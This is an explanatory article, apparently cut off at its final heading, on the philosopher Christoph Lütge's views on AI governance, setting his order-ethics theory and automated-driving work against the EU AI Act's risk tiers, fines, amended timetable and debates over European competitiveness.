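# Christoph Lütge's views on AI regulation and the EU AI Act

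## Who is Christoph Lütge, and what does the EU AI Act require?

Christoph Lütge (born 1969) is a German philosopher and economist who works on business ethics and the ethics of artificial intelligence. He holds the chair of business ethics at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and directs its Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI). Since the late 2010s he has sat on several expert bodies and spoken widely about how states and companies should govern AI. During the same period, the European Union drafted and passed the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. Much of what Lütge has said about regulation predates the Act or its latest amendment, so the dates of his statements and of the law's changes matter.

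### Career and advisory posts

Lütge studied philosophy and business informatics in Braunschweig, Göttingen and Paris. He received his doctorate in philosophy in 1999 and completed his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, at LMU Munich in 2005. In August 2010 he moved to TUM's newly created Peter Löscher Chair of Business Ethics. He is best known there for order ethics, the view that morality in a competitive society should rest mainly on shared rules that benefit everyone.

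Lütge came to AI policy through work on self-driving cars. In 2016 the federal transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed him to the German government's ethics commission on automated driving, which drew up a code for self-driving vehicles. According to TUM's *Selected Presentations Prof. Christoph Lütge*, he presented the code in Singapore and Ottawa in 2017, and in 2018 at Warwick, in Melbourne, and to an audience from Harvard and the MIT Media Lab.

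In 2018 Lütge joined the scientific board of AI4People, a European expert group that proposed ethical principles for AI that year. The IEAI opened in 2019 with Lütge as its director and Facebook as a funder. Since 2021 he has also sat on the academic committee of the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He gave a virtual address when that institute opened, and he spoke at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in 2021, 2023 and 2024. All of these roles are advisory and give him no power to make law.

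In 2021 the Bavarian cabinet dismissed Lütge, who had publicly criticised the COVID-19 lockdowns, from the Bavarian Ethics Council. It said he had repeatedly made public statements that were incompatible with the post. Lütge has rejected the council chair's claim that he gave the impression of speaking with the council's authority.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act began as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, published on 21 April 2021. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed four levels of risk. The final law kept that structure and entered into force on 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it binds companies and authorities in every member state without national parliaments having to turn it into domestic law. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, changed some of its content and much of its timetable.

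The European Commission argued for a special law partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision. A rejected job applicant or benefit claimant then has trouble showing unfair treatment. The Commission thought existing law offered some protection, but not enough.

A system's tier depends mainly on its use. Software that classifies text faces almost no rules when it filters spam but heavy ones when it ranks job applications, even if the underlying technique is the same.

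The top level now covers nine practices that the Act bans outright. They include social scoring, harmful manipulation, the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces for police work. An employer, for example, may not install software that reads the emotions of office staff from their faces. The Digital Omnibus added the ninth ban, which covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also bars providers from selling a general image generator that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material, unless they have taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

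Most of the Act's obligations apply to the next tier, high-risk systems. The Act allows these systems only under duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. A system can enter this tier by two routes, and the duties now start on a different date for each.

One route is the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, which includes education, employment, credit, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Software that sorts CVs for a recruiter is a common example. Its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, will have to assess and reduce the risks, check the quality of the data so that the tool does not discriminate, and build in logs that make results traceable. The provider must also write technical documentation for the authorities and clear instructions for the customer, design the tool so that a person can oversee it, and make it accurate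 and secure. The customer, whom the Act calls the deployer, must have a person oversee the system and must monitor it in use. Both must report serious incidents. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, but a provider who relies on this exemption must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a surgical robot, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU product safety law. Under the Digital Omnibus, a function that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people or property.

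The Act leaves the detailed duties for some products, including motor vehicles, to the sector's own legislation. Most of the Act therefore does not apply directly to self-driving cars, on which Lütge advised the German government. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group and requires the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

The Act mostly requires disclosure for AI systems below the high-risk tier. A customer using a shop's chatbot must be able to know that a machine is answering. Providers of generative AI must make their output identifiable as artificial. Those who publish deepfakes, or AI-written text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, must visibly label that content.

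All other systems fall into the lowest tier, where the Commission places the vast majority of AI systems in use in the EU, including spam filters and AI-enabled video games. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, adds personalised product suggestions. It also lists customer service chatbots among the applications with "no or minimal rules such as transparency obligations", so the line between the two lower tiers is less sharp in practice than in a four-step diagram. Any firm that provides or deploys AI, even in this tier, must take measures to support its staff's understanding of it, though since the Omnibus it need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

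### General-purpose models and fines

The four tiers apply to AI systems, meaning finished applications. They are poorly suited to the large models these applications are built on, since one model can power a homework helper, a recruiting tool and a medical chatbot. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Every provider of such a model must meet transparency and copyright requirements, which include publishing a summary of its training data. Providers of models that may pose systemic risks, because they are very capable or very widely used, must also assess and mitigate those risks.

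Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts submitted to the Commission in July 2025. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises these companies. It can demand technical documentation, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines.

For other breaches, the maximum fines fall into three tiers, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a reproduction of the amended text. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, up to €15 million or 3% for breaching the high-risk or transparency duties, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false or misleading information. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms. For a banned practice, a group with a turnover of €2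 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €140 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks up to €700,000. When setting a fine, the authorities must weigh the gravity of the breach, the harm done, whether the company acted on purpose and how far it cooperated.

### The timetable as of December 2026

The Act takes effect in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the following schedule after the Digital Omnibus.

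| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; end of the grace period for marking the output of older generative systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses, such as recruitment |
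| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys |

The rules in all but the last two rows now apply. The most recent step came only days ago, when the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced the ninth ban on 2 December.

Under the original Act, the high-risk duties for the listed uses would have applied from 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. It delayed the duties for the listed uses by sixteen months and those for products by twelve.

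The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards and many of the national authorities that were to supervise compliance were not ready. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and companies were to rely on the standards to learn what, for example, adequate accuracy or data quality means for their product. The European Union argued that keeping the old date would have raised costs by more than the earlier start was worth. According to the regulation, the changes also do not lower the level of protection. That is hard to reconcile with the delay, at least for the people whom these systems will assess before the requirements apply, although other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, continue to apply to them.

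The high-risk duties will not cover a system that was on the market before they start to apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. One copy sold before then is enough, so a company that lawfully sells the first copy of its recruiting software in November 2027 may keep selling the same version later without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

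As of December 2026, no company has had to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, so claims about how those requirements affect innovation or safety, including Lütge's, are still forecasts.

### The record of his statements

Lütge has not set out his position on AI law in a single work. His views are spread across interviews, podcasts, talks, panel discussions, books and co-written reports. The IEAI's *Press Resources & Downloads* lists interviews with him, podcasts and general press coverage from 2019 to 2026, though some entries feature other members of the institute. TUM's list of his presentations covers 2016 to 2025 and links to recordings or programmes for many of the later talks.

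Both lists consist of titles, which show when and where he spoke and roughly on what subject, but not which view he took. No title names the EU AI Act, though several are on related subjects. In September 2019 he gave an interview titled "Data Privacy and Regulation". Later that year he gave another, "Making AI Systems Fairer Will Require Time, Guidelines", to the news service of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. His chair at TUM announced the second under the title *Interview with Prof. Lütge concerning AI regulation*. He joined a panel on AI governance in Berlin in 2019 and one on AI regulation at an Indian law conference in 2020. In 2024 he lectured in Prague on the governance and ethics of AI and its "current global challenges", and TUM links to a video of the talk.

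The books are easier to consult, but their legal material dates quickly. Lütge wrote *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI* (2021) with Christoph Bartneck, Alan Wagner and Sean Welsh, and the full text is free to download. *The Ethics of Competition* (2019) and *Business Ethics* (2021, with Matthias Uhl) contain the general theory.

The 2019 and 2020 items all precede the Commission's proposal of April 2021, so any recommendations Lütge made in them concern AI regulation in general, not the Act. His comments from the following three years concern a draft still under negotiation, and any statements he made before the summer of 2026 about deadlines refer to a schedule that has since changed.

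## What kind of rules does Lütge want for AI?

Lütge's theory of business ethics predates nearly all his statements about AI. It starts from the problem that a firm that spends money on behaving well can lose business to a rival that does not. In *Wirtschaftsethik ohne Illusionen* ("business ethics without illusions"), Lütge (2012) calls the belief that morality can survive against incentives one of his field's illusions. Order ethics, which the philosopher Karl Homann and others developed in Germany from the early 1990s, puts moral demands into rules that bind all competitors.

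### Why rules and not conscience

Lütge, who spells his name Luetge in some English papers, set out the theory in *Order Ethics* (Luetge, Armbrüster and Müller, 2015). They assume that most social problems have the form of a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by letting the other down, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

An illustration, which is not Lütge's, shows how this works. Two firms sell software that ranks job applicants, a use that the EU AI Act puts in its high-risk tier. Testing costs money, but untested products damage customers' trust in both firms. Their earnings depend on what each of them does:

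| | Firm B tests | Firm B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A tests | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 12 |
| Firm A skips testing | A earns 12, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If firm B tests, firm A earns 12 by skipping and 10 by testing. If B skips, A earns 6 by skipping and 4 by testing. Each firm earns 2 more by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip and earn 6, although each would earn 10 if both tested. If one manager tests out of conscience while the rival skips, the manager's firm earns 4 and the rival earns 12.

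Now suppose a law punishes skipping. The firm weighs the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the expected penalty is 3, skipping earns the firm 9 when its rival tests, compared with 10 for testing. When the rival doesn't test, skipping earns 3, compared with 4 for testing. Any expected penalty above 2 makes testing the better choice in both cases. Both firms then test, neither pays a fine, and each earns 10.

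A purely selfish firm therefore has a reason to support the law that could penalize it, because 10 is more than 6. Once the law is in force, the firm also has a reason to obey it. A rule that passes the second test is incentive-compatible, meaning people and firms follow it out of their own interest. A joint ethics pledge without sanctions would pass only the first test, since each firm could still gain 2 by breaking it.

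Order ethics supports regulation for reasons that have little to do with distrust of business people. Luetge and colleagues argue that only a change of rules alters the situation for everyone at once, and that only rules can carry sanctions. They also doubt that appeals to shared values still work, because modern societies disagree too deeply about morality. People who disagree about what a company owes its neighbours may still accept a rule that benefits each of them. Luetge and colleagues add that people agree more easily on rules than on outcomes, because nobody knows in advance how a rule will turn out in each case.

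In *Business Ethics*, Lütge and Uhl (2021) use Robinson Crusoe to argue against relying on virtue. If Robinson charitably gives Friday half of his stores, both stay hungry. If they cooperate, for example by fishing together, they have more to share. Lütge and Uhl conclude that solutions should address the conditions under which people act rather than their motives. They compare the ethicist to an architect, who decides what a building is for, and the economist to the engineer who makes it stand up. The economist's job in designing a rule includes looking for loopholes.

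This doesn't settle how much regulation there should be. Luetge and colleagues say that a theory built on consent often tends towards fewer rules, but that markets sometimes need more of them to benefit everyone.

### A rival beyond the law's reach

The two-firm example changes if the law binds only firm A. Firm B faces no penalty and skips testing. With an expected penalty of 3, A earns 4 if it tests and 3 if it skips, so it tests, and B earns 12. A earns 6 less than it would under a law that binds both firms and 2 less than it would with no law, which gives it a reason to fight the law or to leave. These figures don't include the effect on job applicants, who may well be better off because A tests. A law that binds every seller in a market, including foreign ones, removes A's disadvantage in that market but not in others where the two firms compete.

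Lütge and his two co-authors see the lack of a global legal order as one of the main challenges to their theory. They expect firms' moral standards to erode quickly in international competition unless customers reward good conduct. They propose that companies form associations, agree on common standards and limit free riding, while campaign groups monitor them and a good reputation becomes worth money. They cite the oil industry, where companies made voluntary environmental and social commitments and backed an initiative for more transparency. They call such arrangements secondary solutions and give priority to improving the law. They also concede that rules written by companies can weaken global institutions, since governments may then put off reforms.

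The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?* asks why leading figures in the AI industry call for stronger rules that could restrict their own companies. One explanation, from order ethics, is that firms stuck at 6 would like a rule that takes all of them to 10. Another is that an established company can gain from rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet. An industry's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule benefits everyone.

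Lütge's general writings concern business as a whole. *Wirtschaftsethik in realistischer Perspektive* (Lütge, 2024) extends the approach to AI and autonomous driving, but his interviews on AI seldom mention incentives. He came closest to the theory in a December 2019 interview with the lighting and sensor company ams OSRAM, where he said that ethics is too important to leave to individuals. He meant ethics at the level of companies or societies, not the personal ethos of the "responsible engineer".

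In the same interview, however, he called legislation only one of many paths, and a long and hard one. His premise was that companies have their own interest in ethics because it helps them spot the risks of AI early. This premise is more optimistic than his theory justifies. In the example above, both firms want everyone to test, but neither gains by testing alone. Self-interest is enough only when a scandal or accident would cost a firm more than the precaution.

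### From principles to particular systems

By 2019, companies, governments and expert groups had published many lists of ethical principles for AI. Lütge had helped write one of them as a member of AI4People. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) summarises AI4People's five principles: AI should bring a clear benefit, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, be fair, and be explicable.

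In his 2019 interview with Communications of the ACM, Lütge said it was time to move beyond lists of principles. The open question for him was what it means to put a principle like "Do no harm" into practice. He wanted "more fine-grained guidelines" for particular systems, software and robots, which people would try out and then refine.

His examples from car software show how detailed he thinks the rules should be. In the ams OSRAM interview, he asked whether a car's camera system needs only the category "person", or whether it must tell a child from an old person or someone in a wheelchair. He also asked how likely the system must be to recognise an object. In 2021 he told dSPACE, a supplier of development tools to carmakers, that his institute was studying how far a truck should stay from a cyclist. He estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the abstract principles for AI are the same around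 the world, but the details can differ. For instance, drivers in Delhi keep much smaller distances than drivers in Germany.

All of these passages are requests for more detail, which is evidence against the view that Lütge opposes detailed rules as such.

He applied the same thinking to transparency. An expert can see what a conventional program does from its published code. An AI system's code is simpler and reveals little, he told Communications of the ACM, because the system's behaviour depends largely on what it has learned from data. He preferred to require explicability, meaning that one can explain, at least in principle or in most cases, how a system reached its result. He imagined a button marked "Explain to me" that would show which input had the most influence. He admitted that it might not help much at first, but expected it to improve as machine translation had.

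Such a button would help a job applicant whom the software rejected because of a wrong date in a CV. It would be less useful against discrimination, because a postcode can act as a proxy for ethnic origin and an explanation of one decision does not reveal a pattern across thousands. Lütge cited the news organisation ProPublica, which compared the results for many defendants and found racial bias in software that American courts use to predict reoffending. Explicability therefore needs to be combined with statistics on outcomes.

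In the ams OSRAM interview, Lütge also rejected guidelines from an "ivory tower" and wanted to work them out with the programmers of the systems. He seems to have kept to this view, since the IEAI lists a 2024 interview with him entitled "Keine Ethikrichtlinien am grünen Tisch entwickeln" (roughly, "Don't develop ethics guidelines at a desk, far from practice"). The title leaves open whether guidelines should be binding. The Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's computing society, and the foundation Stiftung Mercator also saw a gap between principle and practice, and brought senior people from software companies together for almost two years to discuss how to close it.

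Detailed rules can guide a firm in building a system well, or they can prohibit the system from the market until it satisfies every point. Lütge's examples are mostly of guidance, and his complaints are mostly about prohibitions. He told ams OSRAM that Europeans often try to rule out every eventuality by law before they use a safety-critical technology, though he granted that this creates trust. Speaking to dSPACE, he criticised an "everything-or-nothing mindset" in Germany that would hold back autonomous driving until the country was ready for every conceivable case.

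Yet he wants more than guidance. In the dSPACE interview he also called for "uniform directives" for cars that cross borders and said that people had waited for them in vain for years. (The word may translate the German *Richtlinien*, which can mean either guidelines or EU directives.) In IEAI's *AI against covid-19*, a 2020 interview, he said that ethical standards must not stand in the way of innovation but must block AI's negative effects from the start. He gives no test in any of these interviews for deciding which effects justify a block. His examples include both guidance and prohibition, but he does not say where one ends and the other begins. Guidance can easily become prohibition, as when an authority refuses to approve trucks that ignore advice on safe distance.

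### Automated driving as the practical case

Lütge has worked longest on the rules for self-driving vehicles, where his ideas went from an ethics code into a law. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving first met on 30 September 2016 under Udo di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Its members came from philosophy, law, the social sciences, the car industry and software development. In June 2017 it presented a code of 20 rules.

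In TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview from that year, Lütge said that automated driving is acceptable only if it causes less damage than human drivers do. A technology that still kills people can meet this standard if human drivers would do more harm. He also insisted that people must be able to switch the automated control off.

Under the code, a car must accept damage to property or animals if doing so prevents injury to people. If a collision with a person is unavoidable, the car must not choose whom to hit based on personal features, for example by sacrificing an old person to save a young one. Lütge told ams OSRAM that most of the literature on such dilemmas is superfluous because a real car will brake first, and harder than a human would.

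The code also covers liability. 3BL Media's *Germans discuss ethics of automated driving* quotes Lütge as wanting regulations that state when the driver is in control, when the technology is, and who is liable. Responsibility would move to manufacturers and operators. This part of the code fits order ethics best, because a manufacturer that must pay for the damage its cars cause has a financial reason to make them safe.

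Germany passed its law on autonomous driving in July 2021. Kriebitz and colleagues describe it as the first national framework for "level four" vehicles, which drive without a human driver inside a defined area. A person responsible for "technical oversight" must be able to deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve certain manoeuvres. After a fault, the vehicle must stop in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights. The manufacturer must assess risks and detect hacking, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority can request data such as location and speed. In an unavoidable accident, the system must give human life the highest priority and may not weigh one person against another by personal characteristics.

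In 2022 Lütge told the Mexican newspaper Diario Judío that this law drew "to some extent at least" on the commission's recommendations, and that similar European standards should follow. Kriebitz and colleagues also place the law in the tradition of the commission's report. The claim is plausible, but both times it comes from a former member of the commission. The code largely followed Constitutional Court positions that the legislature had to respect anyway, so some of the overlap would probably exist without the commission.

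The law covers unavoidable accidents in less detail than the code does. For instance, it does not define "personal characteristics", which leaves unclear whether obeying the rules counts as one when a car must choose between a pedestrian who is crossing illegally and one who is not. In the 2019 ams OSRAM interview, Lütge said that people who break the rules must be treated differently from those who keep them, and that someone who crosses at a red light runs a higher risk. Three years later, he and his co-authors treated the question as open and assigned it to the public sector. They argued that companies lack the moral legitimacy to settle such conflicts between fundamental norms, and even considered it unconstitutional for companies to set such preferences.

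Here Lütge comes nearest to the missing test for when to guide and when to prohibit. Public rules determine who may be put at risk, while companies develop good practice in areas such as cybersecurity and the design of controls. Lütge and his co-authors still wanted companies to report on the safety of their vehicles and called for more data from neutral sources, although they warned that published details can also help attackers. They regarded the law as a proof of concept that lets a few vehicles into limited areas and can be amended by parliament later. This is a concrete alternative to the everything-or-nothing approach that Lütge had criticised a year earlier.

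AI4People also moved from general principles to one industry. In *Ethical questions and issues identified in the field of autonomous driving* (2020), Lütge called high-level guidelines a good starting point but said that industry and policymakers needed more concrete recommendations. The group's automotive committee supplied them a year later in *AI4People* (Lütge, Poszler and colleagues, 2021). It addressed some to policymakers, who set acceptable standards, and others to the industry. The recommendations cover topics including human oversight, technical safety, privacy, non-discrimination and accountability.

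### Hidden harms and fundamental rights

Incentives work badly where nobody notices the harm. In the two-firm example, a firm gains 2 by skipping the tests. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine must exceed 20 to deter firms. If they catch one in a hundred, it must exceed 200, which a firm that earns at most 12 cannot pay. Discrimination by hiring software is one such harm, because rejected applicants rarely learn how the software treated the others.

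The best reply for order ethics is to make detection part of the rule. If a duty to keep records and open them to inspectors raises the chance of discovery to one in four, a fine just above 8 is enough. Explicability and access to data then make the penalty credible as well as reassuring the public. This argument follows from Lütge's theory, though he does not make it in the interviews. However, a firm that controls its own records has a reason to record little, so someone outside the firm has to check them.

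Rights pose a more basic problem. Suppose the two firms lose nothing by selling biased software because the employers who buy it never notice the bias. Each firm might then earn 12 if neither tests and 10 if both do. The competitors no longer face a dilemma, and the applicants bear all the harm. A theory limited to the competitors' interests would therefore give no reason to correct this outcome.

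Lütge and colleagues can answer that a rule needs the consent of all citizens, including applicants, not just firms. Some absolute bans would pass this test. For example, everyone has a reason to forbid cars to choose between people by age, since nobody knows whether they will be a child or a pensioner when a car has to make that choice. The argument is weaker for ethnic origin, because people know which group they belong to and a majority may expect to gain little from protecting a minority. The philosopher John Rawls dealt with this problem by imagining that people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. Lütge and colleagues instead follow the economist James Buchanan, whose theory has people negotiate from their real, unequal positions. They admit that their theory is not designed for conflicts in which one side can gain only what the other loses.

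In the case of driving, Lütge bases the ban on weighing personal features on human dignity and equality before the law rather than mutual advantage, so it holds whether or not carmakers profit from it. This is in tension with his remark to dSPACE that ethics is risk management and does not mean "complying with principles at all costs". The two positions are compatible if rights set the limits within which risks are weighed, which is roughly how the German rules work. But then the rights in order ethics come from the constitution, not from anyone's interests.

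## What has he said about the AI Act and about Europe, the US and China?

Lütge's clearest published comment on the EU AI Act came in 2022, while the European Parliament was still debating the draft. He told Diario Judío that Europe must pay attention to the costs and benefits of the new standard. He said Europe was "not alone in the world", because the US and China were players too, and that it should avoid rules that make it harder to use AI's opportunities. He concluded, "I think we are on a good path for it."

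Lütge's support for the draft was conditional. He wanted common European standards and judged the draft by its likely effects, but he did not ask Parliament to drop or delay it. Earlier in the interview he said that societies must set limits to prevent discrimination, and that people should make the final decisions about what is acceptable online because technology alone cannot.

In this remark, however, Lütge said little about the Act as a whole. The interviewer had asked about self-driving cars, and he brought up the Act because it would apply "to a certain extent" to the car industry. His "good path" may refer mainly to driving rules, which the final law leaves largely to separate legislation. He also named no provision he would change and no cost he considered too high.

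### Guidelines first, then a workable law

Lütge had been more hesitant a few years earlier. In *An Interview with Christoph Lütge*, published around 2019 by DWIH New York, a German research and innovation centre, he said that regulation "should be approached with caution at this point" because digital markets were still changing quickly. He preferred to start with ethical guidelines that all parts of society would help to write. He argued that lawmakers should know beforehand that a rule would achieve its aim, because a rule that stifles innovation also prevents the ethical benefits the innovation could bring.

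Even then he did not reject binding law. He thought the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, could increase trust in digital technology "without putting the brakes on". He also thought a revised version might become a blueprint for other regions, including the US, where he saw a more liberal attitude to data use.

By June 2022 he was working on how to apply the draft Act. In *On a Risk-Based Assessment Approach to AI Ethics Governance*, Lütge, Hohma and colleagues (2022) adopted the Act's idea of sorting AI systems by risk, but complained that suppliers had no concrete instructions for doing so. Such vagueness can harm both innovation and safety, because a supplier who overestimates the risk may hold back a harmless product, while one who underestimates it may release a dangerous product with too little regulation.

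Some of their other criticisms suggest a need for more oversight. They noted that providers had no general obligation to keep assessing risks throughout a system's life. Most existing tools were also designed for internal self-assessment, which does not ensure that authorities learn of problems or that anyone fixes them.

Lütge and his co-authors proposed a questionnaire that produces a "Reaction Urgency Index". For each type of risk, such as discrimination or poor security, the provider rates six things. Three describe the intensity of the risk, based on how widespread, severe and probable the consequences are. The other three describe the demand for a reaction, based on how strongly the provider perceives the harm, how much society discusses it, and how soon it will occur. The provider adds up the scores, and a heat map shows where action is most urgent. If the overall result is low, the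 company might only have to reassess and report regularly, while a high result could lead to monitoring by the authorities.

An invented example shows a weakness in this method. Suppose each item gets 1 to 3 points. Hiring software that disadvantages older applicants might score 8 of 9 points for intensity but only 3 for reaction demand, because the provider hardly notices the harm, few people discuss it and the effects emerge slowly. A chatbot that occasionally insults customers might score 5 for intensity and 9 for reaction demand. The index would then rank the chatbot as more urgent, with 14 points to the hiring software's 11.

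Lütge and his colleagues called their method a first blueprint and left open how to weight the scores and whether one dimension may offset the other. But whatever the weights, a hidden harm gets a low score for public discussion, so the index works least well for the harms that most need outside supervision.

Lütge did not necessarily change his mind when he moved from "guidelines first" to improving a draft law. In 2019 he had limited his caution to "this point", and in 2021 the Commission made a concrete proposal. In both periods he was concerned that badly designed rules could hold back useful technology.

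### Few statements since the law passed

Lütge has spoken about AI governance several times since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the public announcements reveal little about his view of the Act. He lectured in Prague on 13 September 2024, according to the Czech Academy of Sciences' *Governance and Ethics of AI* (2024). The abstract from CETE-P, the Prague ethics centre that organised the event, mentions "reflections on the European AI Act" but does not indicate whether they were favourable.

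He spoke in Melbourne on 6 October 2025. The University of Melbourne's *Ethics and Governance of AI and LLMs with Prof Christoph Lütge* summarises part of the talk as "regulatory approaches that balance innovation with ethics". This is the organiser's wording, and both supporters and critics of the Act could agree with it.

The IEAI also lists a 2025 podcast with him on NachDenkSeiten, a German political website, and a 2026 article called "Rebellische Maschinen – KI außer Kontrolle" ("Rebellious machines: AI out of control"). Neither entry indicates his position on the Act, and the second does not name him. TUM lists his three addresses to the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which Tsinghua University helps to organise, but does not describe what he said. He gave two of them, in 2021 and 2023, before the EU adopted the Act.

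His most specific recent comments on international competition are about raw materials. In *China Export Controls Highlight EU's Rare Earth Dependence in AI Race*, Besliu (2025) interviewed him for the website Tech Policy Press about China's restrictions on rare earths, metals needed for chips and electric motors. China mines more than 60 percent of the world's supply and controls 85 percent of processing capacity. Lütge, who advises an institute at Tsinghua, said that China "can be a reliable partner" if the political atmosphere improves. He thought Europe could not realistically replace Chinese supplies with Australian and Canadian ones, because those countries have far less. He warned that without a quick solution, Europe would fall further behind China and the US in AI.

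Judging by Besliu's figures, refining seems to be an even tighter bottleneck than mining. A single facility in Wuxi, China, refines roughly 60 percent of the world's dysprosium, one of these metals. New mines elsewhere would not help much if the ore still had to go to China. In this article, Lütge attributed the widening gap to materials and diplomacy and did not mention regulation.

There is no known statement by Lütge on the Act's final text or on the Digital Omnibus. The video of the Prague lecture is the most likely source of his opinion on the finished law, but the lecture took place fourteen months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. It is therefore unknown whether he still thinks Europe is on a good path, and this can't be inferred from his general theory of business ethics.

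### Does regulation put European firms at a disadvantage?

Lütge's 2022 warning about the US and China relies on a familiar argument that he did not spell out. Compliance costs companies money that their competitors abroad do not have to spend, so they develop AI more slowly in Europe or move the work elsewhere. This is the same problem as that of the two software firms in order ethics, except that the competitors are in different countries.

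In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission estimated that complying with the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. The total of €9,000 to €14,500 is roughly 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. This would hurt a company with thin margins but would seldom justify leaving the EU.

An average does not show how the burden differs between firms, though. A company that spends €14,500 on compliance and has ten customers must recover €1,450 from each, while a competitor with a thousand customers needs only €14.50 from each. A uniform rule can therefore favour large companies, including American ones, over European start-ups. The estimate is also a forecast for a draft that later changed, and it cannot be checked against actual costs until the high-risk duties apply.

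*Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a policy paper from October 2025, found that it was difficult to work out what the law requires, particularly where the AI Act overlaps with the laws on medical devices, machinery and financial services. Small and medium-sized firms often struggled to determine which rules applied to a given use and how to show that they complied with several laws at once. The researchers prepared a dossier on each organisation and held interviews of 38 to 55 minutes, with one participant replying in writing.

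Interviews like these are useful for finding where firms have difficulty, but not for measuring how many European companies have the same problem or how much it costs them. People who expect new obligations also have a reason to stress the burden. Still, the finding supports the concern about unclear classification that Lütge and his co-authors had raised three years earlier. The Digital Omnibus has since addressed the overlap for machinery.

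The full study, published as the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, also examines the complexity and timing of the Act's technical standards, companies' access to them and who gets to help write them. A start-up that cannot afford to send staff to standards meetings may have to follow rules shaped by its larger competitors.

How countries administer the Act can add to the uncertainty. In Germany, the early end of the governing coalition in late 2024 delayed the law implementing the Act, according to the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. A ministry draft followed in September 2025. The chamber of commerce DIHK supported its aims but warned of fragmented responsibilities, missing contact points and unclear procedures. Clearer responsibilities would address this complaint without reducing the protection the Act provides.

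The Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, so the claim that foreign rivals escape the cost is only partly right. An American firm that sells recruiting software in Munich will have to meet the same requirements as a Bavarian one. Running the software in Texas does not exempt the firm if customers use the results in the EU.

European firms may still be worse off because most of them sell at home first. An American start-up can grow in its domestic market and pay for EU compliance once it has revenue, whereas a European one faces those costs as soon as it has customers. This disadvantage would shrink if other countries copied the European rules or large companies applied them worldwide. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected some provisions to have considerable influence on global markets, but did not think Europe alone could create a comprehensive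 international standard.

It is harder to establish whether regulation has slowed AI in Europe. Technology companies appear to have occasionally delayed or paused new AI features there, at least partly because of the Act. These decisions affect European businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it. But only about 13.5 percent of European firms used AI in 2024, before any of the Act's duties applied. Companies may have held back in anticipation of the law, but that cannot fully explain such a low figure.

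The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* points to Europe's other handicaps in capital, computing infrastructure, high-quality data and talent, and reports experts' view that the EU has used regulation as a substitute for investment. If the experts are right, relaxing the Act would leave much of the gap in place, because lighter rules would not give start-ups the chips they lack.

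Shortly before the Act entered into force, the German economics ministry's panel of academic advisers gave similar advice. The panel (Wissenschaftlicher Beirat beim Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz, 2024) recommended better infrastructure and room for innovation through regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products under supervision. It also wanted the planned evaluation of the Act to examine the market shares of European providers.

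Market shares alone will not isolate the law's effect, because they also depend on investment and computing power. After the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, it would be more informative to compare products just inside the high-risk category with similar ones just outside it. The companies making them face the same shortage of capital, but only those with high-risk products bear the full cost of compliance.

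### When rules help business

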